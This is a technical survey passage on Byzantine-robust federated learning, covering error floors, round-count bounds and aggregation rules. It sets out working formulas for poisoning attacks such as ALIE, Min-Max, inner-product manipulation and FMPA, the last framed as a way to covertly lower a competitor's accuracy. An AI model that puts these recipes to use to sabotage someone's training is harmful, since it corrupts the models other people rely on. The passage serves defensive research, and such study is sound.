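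For a given rule, $\kappa^*$ is the smallest coefficient that works whatever the updates are and whichever $n - f$ clients are honest. Computing it exactly is hard, so the proofs bound it from above with an argument that covers every case, and from below with a bad example, of which one is enough. For Multi-Krum with $m = n - f$, the example has $f$ clients at −1, $n - 2f$ at 0 and $f$ just below 1. The group near 1 scores slightly better than the group at −1, so the rule averages the updates at 0 with those near 1. If the clients near 1 are the dishonest ones, the result is positive although the honest mean is negative.

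For 100 clients with 10 Byzantine, their formulas give:

| Rule | $\kappa^*$ is at least | $\kappa^*$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | 0.125 | – |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 90 updates | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The upper bound for Multi-Krum is well under half of Krum's, which is consistent with its better performance in practice. But the ranges overlap between 1.20 and 2.62, so the bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case. Averaging only a few updates brings no provable gain, because with these numbers the upper bound starts to fall only at $m = 39$.

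If $B^2 = 2$, the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ requires a rule with a coefficient $\kappa$ below 0.5. The lower bounds show that Krum and this version of Multi-Krum both fail to meet this requirement with 10 attackers among 100, although the breakdown point for an ideal rule is 25. They may still work, since the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the convergence proof no longer covers them.

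### Trusted data as a way past the majority limit

Both impossibility arguments depend on the server knowing only what the clients send. With a small trusted dataset of its own, the server can choose between two groups of clients that otherwise look equally plausible. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a dataset to tolerate a Byzantine majority, as long as at least one client is honest in every round.

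The server computes a trial loss on its own data and checks how much each client's update, applied alone, would lower it. The server ignores any update that would raise the loss. It weights the clients whose updates lower the loss in proportion to the improvement, blended with their weight from the previous round. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are Byzantine, and the Byzantine set may change between rounds, which momentum alone cannot handle.

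A second version, AutoBant, searches directly for the combination of updates that lowers the trial loss most. With small enough steps and enough rounds, the bound on its average squared gradient norm comes down to

$$3\delta_1 + 2\zeta(N)$$

The first term comes from data heterogeneity. Molodtsov and colleagues assume that the squared distance between each honest client's gradient and the overall gradient is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2\|\nabla f\|^2$, where $f$ is now the overall loss, so $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ correspond to $G^2$ and $B^2$. The second term is the error from judging updates on only $N$ trusted examples, and it shrinks roughly as $1/N$. Neither term grows with the number of attackers.

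The proof requires $\delta_2$ to be below 1/12. Clients that similar would have a breakdown point of at least 48% even without trusted data. The proof therefore raises the limit on Byzantine clients from just under half to all but one, but only for populations whose disagreement hardly grows as the model moves away from the optimum. It does not cover a population with $B^2 = 2$, where ordinary methods lose their guarantee once a quarter of the clients are Byzantine.

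The trusted data also has to resemble the clients' data, or the server will reject honest clients whose data differs from it. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring a representative sample from all devices, because collecting one would defeat the privacy purpose of federated learning. They also report an error in the convergence proof of Zeno, an earlier method. Zeno's server draws new trial data in every round and uses it to choose the update, but the proof treats the updated model as independent of that data.

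Their most demanding test used heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a public dataset as the trusted data. Four of the five clients were Byzantine and sent the honest average multiplied by −0.5. They report the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Bant scored 0.946 under attack and 0.953 without it. FLTrust, an earlier method that also keeps trusted data on the server, fell from 0.952 to 0.061, so trusted data is not enough by itself. Bant's F1 score dropped from 0.830 to 0.676, as F1 penalises false alarms more heavily when the condition is rare.

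## Proofs about how many extra rounds an attack can force

An attack can force extra rounds even when it leaves no error floor. In the momentum bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, the error goes to zero, but more slowly when more clients are Byzantine. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out how many rounds an attack can add when the loss is convex, and proved that no algorithm can avoid these extra rounds in general.

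### The bound for convex losses

In their setting, $m$ clients train together and a fraction $\alpha$ of them, below one half, is Byzantine. All honest clients draw from the same data distribution, and each computes one gradient per round. An honest gradient is correct on average and never more than a distance $V$ from the true gradient. The search for the best model stays within a distance $D$ of the starting point. Training succeeds when the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term, the number of rounds this takes is

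$$T \approx D^2V^2\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m} + \frac{\alpha^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

With $D$ and $V$ fixed, this is $1/(\varepsilon^2 m) + \alpha^2/\varepsilon^2$. Without Byzantine clients, only $1/(\varepsilon^2 m)$ remains.

Their algorithm, ByzantineSGD, reaches the target in about this many rounds with high probability, whatever the attackers do. The lower bound, stated for $\alpha$ below 10%, shows that on some problems every algorithm needs this many. If the loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$, then $\mu\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon^2$ in both terms, so training takes fewer rounds, but the attack still increases the number of rounds by the same factor.

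### Where the extra rounds come from

Over $T$ rounds, $m$ honest clients compute $mT$ gradients, and the noise in their average is about $V/\sqrt{mT}$. The term $1/(\varepsilon^2 m)$ is the number of rounds needed to reduce this noise to the level the target requires.

One client's average over $T$ rounds is noisier, at about $V/\sqrt{T}$, so a Byzantine client can keep a bias of that size and still look honest. If all the Byzantine clients are biased in the same direction, they shift the overall average by about $\alpha V/\sqrt{T}$, and bringing this shift below the required level takes $\alpha^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Adding honest clients averages out their random noise but does not reduce a bias shared by a fixed fraction of clients.

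ByzantineSGD holds attackers to this limit by having the server keep two running totals for each client: the sum of its gradients, and the sum of each gradient's inner product with the model's displacement from the starting point. The server permanently removes a client if either total is too far from the median client's, with a tolerance that grows like $\sqrt{T}$, or if any single gradient is too far from the median. Honest clients pass these checks with high probability. Some Byzantine clients may also pass, but the damage they can do stays within the bound. Training continues after a removal without a restart.

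If the server treated each round separately, each client would have to average about $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradients in every round to make outliers visible, over at least $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is a million gradients per client. ByzantineSGD needs about 300 per client when 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine, if all constants are set to one.

The lower bound comes from a problem with one parameter, where the server only has to find out whether the loss slopes up or down. Suppose honest gradients average either +0.01 or −0.01, with noise of standard deviation 1. With 10,000 honest clients and no attackers, the server needs four rounds to get the sign right about 98% of the time.

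Now suppose that 10% of the clients are Byzantine. After 100 rounds, each honest client's average follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on +0.01 or −0.01. These two curves overlap almost completely, and the Byzantine clients can fill in the small part where they differ, so that the server receives the same collection of averages in both cases. This works for about 195 rounds, during which the server can do no better than guess which centre is the true one. If only 5% are Byzantine, it works for about 44 rounds. More clients would not help, because the two collections would still match.

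### Why adding clients stops helping

Dividing the attacked number of rounds by the attack-free number gives the slowdown:

$$\frac{1/(\varepsilon^2 m) + \alpha^2/\varepsilon^2}{1/(\varepsilon^2 m)} = 1 + \alpha^2 m$$

| Clients | 5% Byzantine | 10% Byzantine | 20% Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 11 | 41 |

The slowdown is larger with 1,000 clients than with 100 because the attack-free run gets ten times faster, while the attacked run speeds up much less. When 10% of clients are Byzantine, going from 100 to 1,000 clients cuts the number of rounds by 45%, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it by only another 8%.

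The two terms are equal at $m = 1/\alpha^2$, which is 400 clients if 5% are Byzantine, 100 at 10% and 25 at 20%. Beyond that point, adding any number of clients can at most halve the remaining rounds.

Total computation is the number of rounds times the number of clients, or $(1 + \alpha^2 m)/\varepsilon^2$ gradients. Without attackers, it does not depend on $m$, so extra clients save time without adding computation. Under attack, it grows with $m$. With 10% Byzantine clients, going from 100 to 1,000 clients saves 45% of the rounds but requires 5.5 times as many gradients.

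These ratios overstate the slowdown when the target is loose, because they leave out the smaller term in the upper bound. That term, $1/\varepsilon$, is the number of steps that gradient descent needs even with perfect gradients, and an attack does not change it. With 1,000 clients, 10% of them Byzantine, and all constants set to one, including the term gives a slowdown by a factor of 1.9 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 6 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The factor approaches 11 only for still stricter targets. The slowdown also depends heavily on the Byzantine share. At 0.1%, the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, the number of rounds would double only if a million clients took part in each one.

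A similar threshold applies to the amount of data. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that uses only a few of many input variables, trained on $N$ examples spread evenly over $m$ machines. Their error bound has a statistical part proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and an attack part proportional to $\alpha\sqrt{m}/\sqrt{N}$. The attack part is of the same order as the statistical part or smaller as long as $\alpha$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is again 10% for 100 machines.

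### Lasting error and extra work together

When clients hold different data, an attack can leave an error floor and also slow the approach to it. Shi and colleagues, who split the total error into these two parts, proved lower bounds on both for the same class of methods. They count queries, where one query means that every honest client computes one gradient. Their bounds depend on four quantities:

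- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest client's gradient noise.
- $G^2$ caps the variance between honest clients' true gradients, everywhere and not just at the best model.
- $\delta$ is the server's estimate of the Byzantine fraction, which must be at least the true fraction.
- $\rho$ describes the quality of the aggregation rule. The product $\rho\delta$ is the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ from the error-floor theorems.

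The floor on the gradient norm is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\rho\delta}\,G$. For a non-convex loss, such as that of a neural network, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the floor takes at least a constant times

$$\frac{L E \sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}\left(\rho\delta + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)m}\right) + \frac{L E}{\varepsilon^2}$$

queries, where $L$ limits the curvature and $E$ is the excess loss at the start. Here $\varepsilon$ refers to the gradient norm, whereas Alistarh and colleagues use it for the loss. When noise dominates, halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many queries. For strongly convex losses the same bracket appears, multiplied by $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many.

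Heterogeneity raises the error floor but does not appear in the query count. Clients can average away noise by computing more gradients, so noise increases the query count and leaves the floor unchanged. A poor aggregation rule increases both the floor and the query count.

The number of clients appears only in the second part of the bracket, and the proof for strongly convex losses shows why. Suppose the true gradient at the starting point is $2\varepsilon$, and each honest client averages $k$ gradients before sending. The variance between their updates is then $\sigma^2/k$, however many clients there are. The coefficient allows the rule a squared error of up to $\rho\delta\sigma^2/k$. If this is at least $4\varepsilon^2$, the rule may return zero, and the model does not move. Moving it therefore takes more than $\rho\delta\sigma^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ gradients per client.

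With 100 clients and $\delta$ at 10%, the lowest possible value of $\rho\delta$ is 0.125, which makes the bracket 13.6 times its attack-free value of 1/100. Theory guarantees a value of 0.84 for the trimmed mean, which makes the bracket about 85 times its attack-free value. Alistarh and colleagues' formula gives a factor of only 2 for the same numbers, mainly because it assumes the best possible way of combining the updates. Shi and colleagues assume the worst rule with a given coefficient, so a real trimmed mean may need far fewer queries than the factor of 85 suggests.

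The estimate $\delta$ also matters because the server must set its rule before it knows how many clients are Byzantine. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that a rule built for $\hat f$ Byzantine clients, when there are really $f \le \hat f$ among $n$, has a coefficient of at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

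With 10 Byzantine clients among 100, the minimum is 0.125 if the estimate of their number is correct, 0.29 if the estimate is 20 and 0.8 if it is 40. Guessing too low is much worse, because if ten attackers all send the same enormous number, a trimmed mean that drops nine values at each end keeps one of those numbers in the average.

### Reaching the bounds

Shi and colleagues also designed methods that come close to their lower bounds. These methods use Nesterov's acceleration, in which the server moves the model a little further in the direction of its last step and the clients compute their next gradients at that point. For strongly convex problems without noise, the number of steps then grows with the square root of the condition number, the ratio $L/\mu$ between the largest and smallest curvature, instead of with the condition number itself. The methods also use variance reduction, in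 which each client averages a batch of gradients before sending the result. This reduces the noise that can hide an attack.

This method needs a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ more queries than the lower bound when applied directly to strongly convex problems. Restarting it repeatedly and doubling the batch size each time removes that factor. For non-convex losses, the server adds a bowl-shaped penalty around the current model, approximately solves the resulting strongly convex problem, and repeats this from the new model. The resulting query count matches the lower bound except for a logarithmic factor in the term that does not depend on noise.

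Shi and colleagues call the strongly convex bounds tight too, but this is true only if the condition number is treated as a constant. Their upper bound multiplies the noise terms by the condition number to the power 3/2, a factor that is missing from the lower bound and equals 1,000 when the condition number is 100.

They tested only the basic accelerated method, because the restarted and penalised versions are complicated to tune. They used handwritten digits sorted by label, so that clients held very different data, and compared the method with stochastic gradient descent, both ordinary and with momentum. They ran each method for 45 passes over the data against nine attacks, with each of fourteen aggregation rules.

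Shi and colleagues tested logistic regression, a simple convex classifier, with 2 Byzantine clients out of 10. They compared combinations of method and rule by the best accuracy each reached during training under the attack that hurt it most. The accelerated method did best with most rules, and its training curves rose faster and ended higher. For a convolutional neural network with 5 Byzantine clients out of 30, it was best in most cases, though momentum was competitive.

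These results support the method's design more than they support the bounds, which predict how the number of queries changes with the target accuracy, the noise and the number of clients. Reporting the best accuracy reached during training also hides any later collapse.

Query counts do not translate directly into time, because each query lasts as long as the slowest honest client takes to respond, and the count leaves out communication and the server's own work. The lower bounds also describe worst cases, so a given attack on a given neural network may force far fewer extra queries.

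### Local steps, partial participation and asynchronous training

The bounds above assume that every client takes part in every round and the server waits for all of them. Later proofs relax these assumptions but give less information about the smallest possible number of extra rounds.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analysed FedAvg with a robust rule, random sampling of clients and $K$ local steps per round. Most of their error bound resembles the one for attack-free FedAvg and vanishes with more rounds. The attack adds a term that does not vanish, of the order of

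$$\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + G^2\right)$$

In this bound, the attack mainly raises the error floor. Taking more local steps ($K$) lowers the part of the floor that comes from noise, because each update then averages more gradients. In image-classification tests, raising $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks.

When the server samples clients, every extra round is another chance to draw too many Byzantine ones, so longer training requires larger samples. With 150 clients, 15 of them Byzantine, the server must sample 26 per round to be 99% sure of never drawing too many in 500 rounds. If an attack triples the training to 1,500 rounds, it must sample only slightly more, 29 per round.

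Low participation also slows training directly. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), each client takes part in a round with probability $p$, and the bound on the average squared gradient norm has the form

$$\frac{A}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta C}{p} + \text{a floor due to heterogeneity}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A$ depends on the starting point, and $C$ grows with the noise and the Byzantine fraction. With the best step size, the part that shrinks is proportional to $\sqrt{AC/(pT)}$, so halving participation at least doubles the number of rounds that the bound requires.

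In asynchronous training, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, so fast clients have more influence. If one of ten clients is Byzantine and sends ten updates for every one from each other client, it sends 10 of every 19 updates, which is a majority. Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, therefore count Byzantine updates instead of Byzantine clients. For convex losses, they prove that the error shrinks towards zero as honest updates accumulate, and that without attackers it does so at the best rate for asynchronous training. Their proof assumes that Byzantine clients send less than half of all updates at every point in training, and that no client's delays vary too widely.

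Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*. In their algorithm, Throttle, a client's first update in a round has weight $1/n$, and its later ones have weights $1/q$, $1/q^2$ and so on. However many updates a client sends, their total weight stays below $1/n + 1/(q-1)$. With ten clients and $q = 11$, flooding the server can at most double a client's weight, from 0.1 to 0.2. A larger $q$ limits flooding more tightly but makes training more like synchronous training, where fast clients wait for slow ones.

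Throttle is more vulnerable to clients that send nothing. A round closes only when every client has reported, so a silent Byzantine client can hold it open while the weights of the honest clients' repeated updates shrink towards zero. The convergence bound counts steps by their weight, so it does not guarantee further progress during such a stall.

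## Simulated attacks that stop training or lower accuracy

Most simulations of Byzantine clients use the same few untargeted attacks, which aim to make the global model worse in general rather than to make it produce a chosen output. In the formulas below, $h$ is the average of the honest updates in a round, and $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine.

### Noise, flipped signs and reversed averages

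In the Gaussian noise attack, a Byzantine client ignores its data and sends a random vector:

$$\Delta = z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each Byzantine client sends a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the $d$ parameters. After plain averaging, the noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{fd}/n$, which is $100\sigma$ with $f = 4$ Byzantine clients among $n = 20$ and a million parameters. The noise has no preferred direction, but steps this long can keep the model from settling. The main damage under averaging is therefore failed convergence, or an error floor if $\sigma$ is small. Krum usually rejects these vectors because they lie far from all the others. The median is also fairly robust, since about as many noisy values fall above the honest ones as below. Li and colleagues used a variant that adds noise to the attacker's own update. This noise has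 a mean of 0.1, so it also pushes every parameter steadily upwards.

Sign flipping multiplies the client's own honest update by a negative number:

$$\Delta = -\lambda \Delta_k$$

If all clients hold similar data, the average of all updates is roughly $\left(1 - \frac{f}{n}(1+\lambda)\right)h$. With 4 of 20 clients Byzantine, $\lambda = 1$ leaves 60% of the honest step $h$ and slows training, while any $\lambda$ above 4 reverses the step and makes training diverge. In Li and colleagues' version for FedAvg, a Byzantine client flips the sign of its gradient at every local step, so it increases its own loss throughout the round.

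Inner-product manipulation needs knowledge of the honest average, because every Byzantine client sends

$$\Delta = -\epsilon h$$

Under plain averaging, as described earlier, a small $\epsilon$ shortens the combined update and a large one reverses it. Against Krum, a small $\epsilon$ can be the more dangerous choice. Suppose that honest updates scatter around $h$ at a typical distance $s$. Two honest updates are then about $\sqrt{2}\,s$ apart, while the distance from an honest update to the Byzantine one is about

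$$\sqrt{s^2 + (1+\epsilon)^2\|h\|^2}$$

The second distance is shorter whenever $(1+\epsilon)\|h\| < s$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, this happens once the scatter is more than 1.5 times as long as the honest average, which is common late in training. The Byzantine updates are also identical, so the distance between them is zero. Krum therefore selects one of them, and the model takes half an honest step backwards.

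The same attack only slows training under averaging, but it can stop progress under Krum, though the model does not necessarily diverge. As the model gets worse, $\|h\|$ usually grows, and eventually the Byzantine update no longer looks central. The error then stays near a floor, which is consistent with Krum's convergence proof.

### Shifts hidden within honest variation

"A Little Is Enough", or ALIE, exploits the scatter of honest updates directly. For each parameter $i$, the attackers compute the honest mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, then all send

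$$\Delta_i = \mu_i - z s_i$$

or the same with a plus sign. They choose the largest $z$ for which

$$\phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$. The formula places the Byzantine value so that enough honest clients lie beyond it to form a majority together with the attackers, and the median then lands on or near the Byzantine value. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, seven honest clients must lie beyond it, so $z$ is only 0.16. With 24 attackers among 50, two are enough, and $z$ rises to 1.43.

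In a made-up example with one parameter, seven honest clients send 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8. Their mean and median are both 1.0. Four Byzantine clients then send 0.7, which is close to what the ALIE formula gives. The last column shows the results if they send −20 instead.

| Rule | Result when attackers send 0.7 | Result when attackers send −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.89 | −6.64 |
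| Median | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping four at each end | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Krum with $f = 4$ | 0.70 | 0.8 or 1.2 (a tie) |

The value 0.7 lies well inside the honest range, so no test for outliers would catch it. It moves the median by 0.3 but the plain average by only 0.11. Early in training, this slows progress somewhat. Later, the honest average shrinks while the scatter remains. If every number in the example is 0.9 lower, the honest average is 0.1, the plain average is about −0.01 and the median is −0.2. A server using the median then moves the model in the wrong direction, by twice the length of an honest step. The bias has the same sign every round, so it doesn't average out, and its main effect is to lower the final accuracy.

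Min-Max and Min-Sum also stay close to the honest updates, but they measure closeness by the distance between whole vectors. Both start from the honest average and add a harmful direction $p$:

$$\Delta = h + \gamma p$$

Common choices for $p$ are the reversed average scaled to length 1, the reversed signs of the average, and the negative of the standard deviations. The attacker then searches for the largest $\gamma$ that meets a condition on distance. Writing $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$ for honest updates, the conditions are

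$$\text{Min-Max:} \quad \max_j \|\Delta - \Delta_j\| \le \max_{j,k} \|\Delta_j - \Delta_k\|$$

$$\text{Min-Sum:} \quad \sum_j \|\Delta - \Delta_j\|^2 \le \max_k \sum_j \|\Delta_k - \Delta_j\|^2$$

Min-Max keeps the Byzantine update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. If honest updates are all about $\sqrt{2}\,s$ apart, this permits a shift of length $s$. ALIE's shift has length $zs$, which is only about a sixth as long when 4 of 20 clients are attackers. Min-Max and Min-Sum mainly lower final accuracy, and can do so under Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

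In the Mimic attack, every Byzantine client copies the update of one honest client, so no test on a single round's updates can tell the copies from the original. Under averaging with 4 attackers among 20 clients, the copied client's weight rises from 1/16 (about 6%) to 5/20 (25%). This adds a little noise when clients hold similar data, but when their data differs, the model fits the copied client's data at the expense of the rest, and overall accuracy falls. Krum is especially vulnerable because it gives several identical updates good scores.

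### Differences between aggregation rules

Comparing the attacks one rule at a time shows large differences that the formulas only suggest. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) trained an image classifier on evenly shuffled CIFAR-10 data with 20% of the clients Byzantine. It reported the share of the attack-free accuracy that each attack removed, so a 50% loss means that accuracy fell from, for example, 80% to 40%.

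| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss under ALIE | Loss under inner-product manipulation | Loss under Min-Max | Loss under Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 67.4% | 38% | 29% | 25% | 48% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 35% | 24% | 46% | 49% |
| Median | 80.6% | 38% | 31% | 51% | 57% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.2% | 36% | 24% | 53% | 22% |
| Centered clipping | 83.9% | 14% | 12% | 29% | 22% |
| DnC | 84.2% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 4% |

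DnC (divide and conquer) finds the direction along which the updates vary most and discards the updates farthest along it. It is well suited to countering the attacks in the table because a shift shared by all attackers creates such a direction. ALIE has some advantage in the comparison because its attackers knew the statistics of all updates, while those in the other attacks saw only the Byzantine clients' own data.

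The damage depended as much on the task as on the aggregation rule. On handwritten digits, with data again evenly shuffled, the median lost only 2% of its accuracy under ALIE and 8% under Min-Max.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues benchmarked 15 attacks against 17 defences. They tested each pair on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two levels of data heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 settings. Eight of the attacks are untargeted, and the other seven are designed to make the model produce outputs the attacker has chosen.

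The experiments used the datasets MNIST (the standard set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The training algorithms were FedSGD and FedOpt, a variant of FedAvg in which the server can choose its own step size. The step size was 1, which makes FedOpt work like FedAvg as described above. Clients received either evenly shuffled data or a random, unbalanced mix of classes, and all of them took part in every round.

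The table gives the final accuracy for each untargeted attack, averaged over the defences, algorithms and levels of heterogeneity.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| ALIE | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |
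| Fang et al.'s directed-deviation attack | 60.9% | 50.5% |

On MNIST, inner-product manipulation did the most damage, but five other attacks came within five points of it. On CIFAR-10, noise, sign flipping and the directed-deviation attack did far more damage than the others, and ALIE lowered accuracy by only about one point. ALIE showed the reverse pattern in the 2023 experiments, with large losses on CIFAR-10 and small ones on digits. An attack's rank therefore depends heavily on its settings, the network and the data.

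The ranking of attacks by damage also changed with the share of Byzantine attackers. In the benchmark's MNIST tests, raising that share from 10% to 48% reduced accuracy by another 15% under Gaussian noise and 35% under sign flipping. This fits the formulas, since additional sign-flipping attackers all push in the same direction, while independent noise partly cancels out.

### Why simple attacks often do more damage

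Some attackers limit the strength of their attack to make it look honest. This helps them only against a defence that would have stopped a stronger attack. In the example with eleven clients, sending −20 moved the median and the trimmed mean farther than the carefully chosen 0.7 did, because both rules depend on a value's rank and hardly on its size. The attackers had a reason to send the less extreme value only against Krum. A crude attack that ruins some defences can therefore do more damage, averaged over many defences, than a subtle attack that slightly harms them all.

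ALIE shows most clearly how small perturbations can limit an attack's damage. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weak result on CIFAR-10 to the small $z$ that its formula produces, and suggest tuning $z$ by hand. They think Gaussian noise succeeds partly because honest updates come to resemble a Gaussian distribution as training converges, which makes the noise harder to identify. This is less convincing, because a vector's size can expose it even if its distribution has the right shape. Their stronger explanation is that large perturbations do great harm to defences that look for specific kinds of outlier and have no robust statistic to fall back on.

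The comparison doesn't show that simple attacks are better in general. The benchmark mostly used the settings from each attack's original paper, but an attacker who knows the defence can tune them. Gaussian noise was also weaker on MNIST than every other attack except Mimic.

### Skewed data and FedSGD

Both skewed data and FedSGD usually made the attacks more harmful. For MNIST, averaging the benchmark's results over all eight untargeted attacks gives:

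| Setting | Accuracy without attack | Mean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedSGD, evenly shuffled | 96.9% | 75.5% |
| FedSGD, skewed | 93.7% | 46.6% |
| FedOpt, evenly shuffled | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| FedOpt, skewed | 91.4% | 55.0% |

Skewed data spreads out the honest updates, so attacks designed to stay within this spread can make larger shifts. With FedSGD, accuracy under Min-Max fell from 87.2% on evenly shuffled data to 27.6% on skewed data. Gaussian noise, which does not depend on the spread, did less damage on skewed MNIST data than on shuffled data under both algorithms.

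The shape of the spread matters as well as its width. In another made-up example, seven honest clients send 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0. The mean is again 1.0 and the standard deviation is almost the same as in the earlier example, but the values are skewed, so the median is 0.2 too low even without attackers. Two Byzantine clients that send very low values bring it down to 0.7, an error of 0.3. In the symmetric example, the same two clients would cause an error of only 0.2. Attackers can thus add to an error that the median makes anyway, as Karimireddy and colleagues found for honest gradients with a skewed distribution.

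Some of the accuracy lost under attack on skewed data is due to the skew itself. Li and colleagues found that several robust rules failed on skewed data even with no Byzantine clients. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs with FedSGD, moving from shuffled to skewed data lowered the mean accuracy under attack by 15 points, from 63.6% to 48.4%. Accuracy without an attack also fell, by nearly 12 points, so the loss due to the attacks grew only from 11 points to 15.

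Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of FedSGD to its frequent aggregation, which lets small deviations build up. The theory of Allouah and colleagues predicts that the local steps FedOpt clients take before each update should also help. But FedOpt clients did five times as much local training in each round, so the attacked models had more opportunity to learn. The pattern also has exceptions, such as ALIE on shuffled MNIST data, which left an accuracy of 88.7% with FedSGD and only 53.1% with FedOpt.

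### What averages and final accuracy leave out

The benchmark's average accuracy of 56% combines high accuracy with some defences and much lower accuracy with others. Averaged over the untargeted attacks on MNIST, accuracy was 92.0% with FLTrust, which uses trusted data on the server, 83.3% with DnC, and 38.5% with bucketing, which groups the updates before applying Krum.

Plain averaging reached 62.4%, ahead of Krum at 58.4%, Multi-Krum at 57.2% and the trimmed mean at 59.1%. Several of the eight attacks make small shifts that target robust rules and hardly move an average. Averaging is still unsafe because a single client can set its result to anything. On CIFAR-10, all three robust rules did better than averaging.

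The benchmark's training schedule also makes it unusually hard to tell a delay from a lasting loss. Clients divide their step size by 100 halfway through the run, and by 100 again after 80% of it. In a 500-round run, the last 250 rounds together can therefore move the model only about as far as one and a half rounds at the full step size. Smaller steps can still improve accuracy by reducing noise, but a model that is far behind at round 250 cannot catch up.

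If an attack only shortened every step to 60% of its proper length, a model whose training ended at round 250 would have covered the distance of 150 normal rounds. The benchmark would record this delay as lost accuracy. Some defences also learned slowly on skewed data because they rejected so many updates, and Zhang and colleagues gave these a smaller step size, which makes the defences harder to compare. The figures are good evidence that an attack leaves a worse model after a fixed amount of training, but weaker evidence of a permanent error floor.

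### Attacks that choose how much accuracy to remove

An operator may investigate a large drop in accuracy but could mistake a five-point loss for an ordinary result. The 2023 study that compared losses by aggregation rule also introduced the Flexible Model Poisoning Attack (FMPA), which can aim for a loss of a given size. A company might use it to make a competitor's model slightly worse than its own.

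FMPA needs no access to honest updates. The attacker first predicts the next global model from the earlier ones that the server has broadcast, with a standard forecasting method called double exponential smoothing:

$$a_t = \alpha w_t + (1-\alpha)a_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = \alpha a_t + (1-\alpha)b_{t-1}$$

$$\hat{w}_{t+1} = \frac{2-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,a_t - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,b_t$$

Here $a_t$ is a running average of past models, and $b_t$ is a running average of the $a_t$ values. The gap between them shows how fast the model is changing, and the last formula projects that change one round ahead.

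The attacker then retrains the predicted model on its own data until accuracy falls to the desired level, while a penalty keeps the parameters close to their predicted values. This gives a target model $\tilde{w}$. If the server averages the updates, each Byzantine client can steer the global model to this target by sending

$$\Delta = \bar{\Delta} + \frac{n}{\eta f}\left(\tilde{w} - \hat{w}_{t+1}\right)$$

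where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update that the Byzantine clients would have sent if they were honest. The correction is the one in the lemma of Blanchard and colleagues, with a forecast in place of exact knowledge. For example, suppose that 20% of clients are Byzantine, $\eta = 1$, and one parameter should end at 1.7 when the forecast is 2.0. Each attacker must lower its value by $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. An attacker who does not know the factor $n/(\eta f)$ raises it step by step and checks the effect on its own data.

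Zhang and colleagues tried to lower CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.5, 5 or 10 points under each of nine aggregation rules. In 22 of the 27 cases, the drop was within one point of the goal. Under plain averaging, the drop missed the goal by at most 0.43 points. The largest misses were for the 10-point goal, at 2.17 points with the median and 3.29 with DnC. These errors fit the attack's derivation, which assumes averaging and has no guarantee for rules that drop or reorder updates.

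A second version of FMPA aims to lower accuracy as much as possible. In each round, the attacker measures how far its own clients' honest updates lie from the predicted update, and keeps the malicious update no further from the prediction than the most distant of them. This attack removed 56% of Krum's accuracy and 58% of the trimmed mean's, more than any attack in the table of losses by rule. Against the median it removed 51%, less than Min-Sum. All the attacks became weaker when the server drew a random sample of clients each round, because the attackers could no longer send updates in every round.

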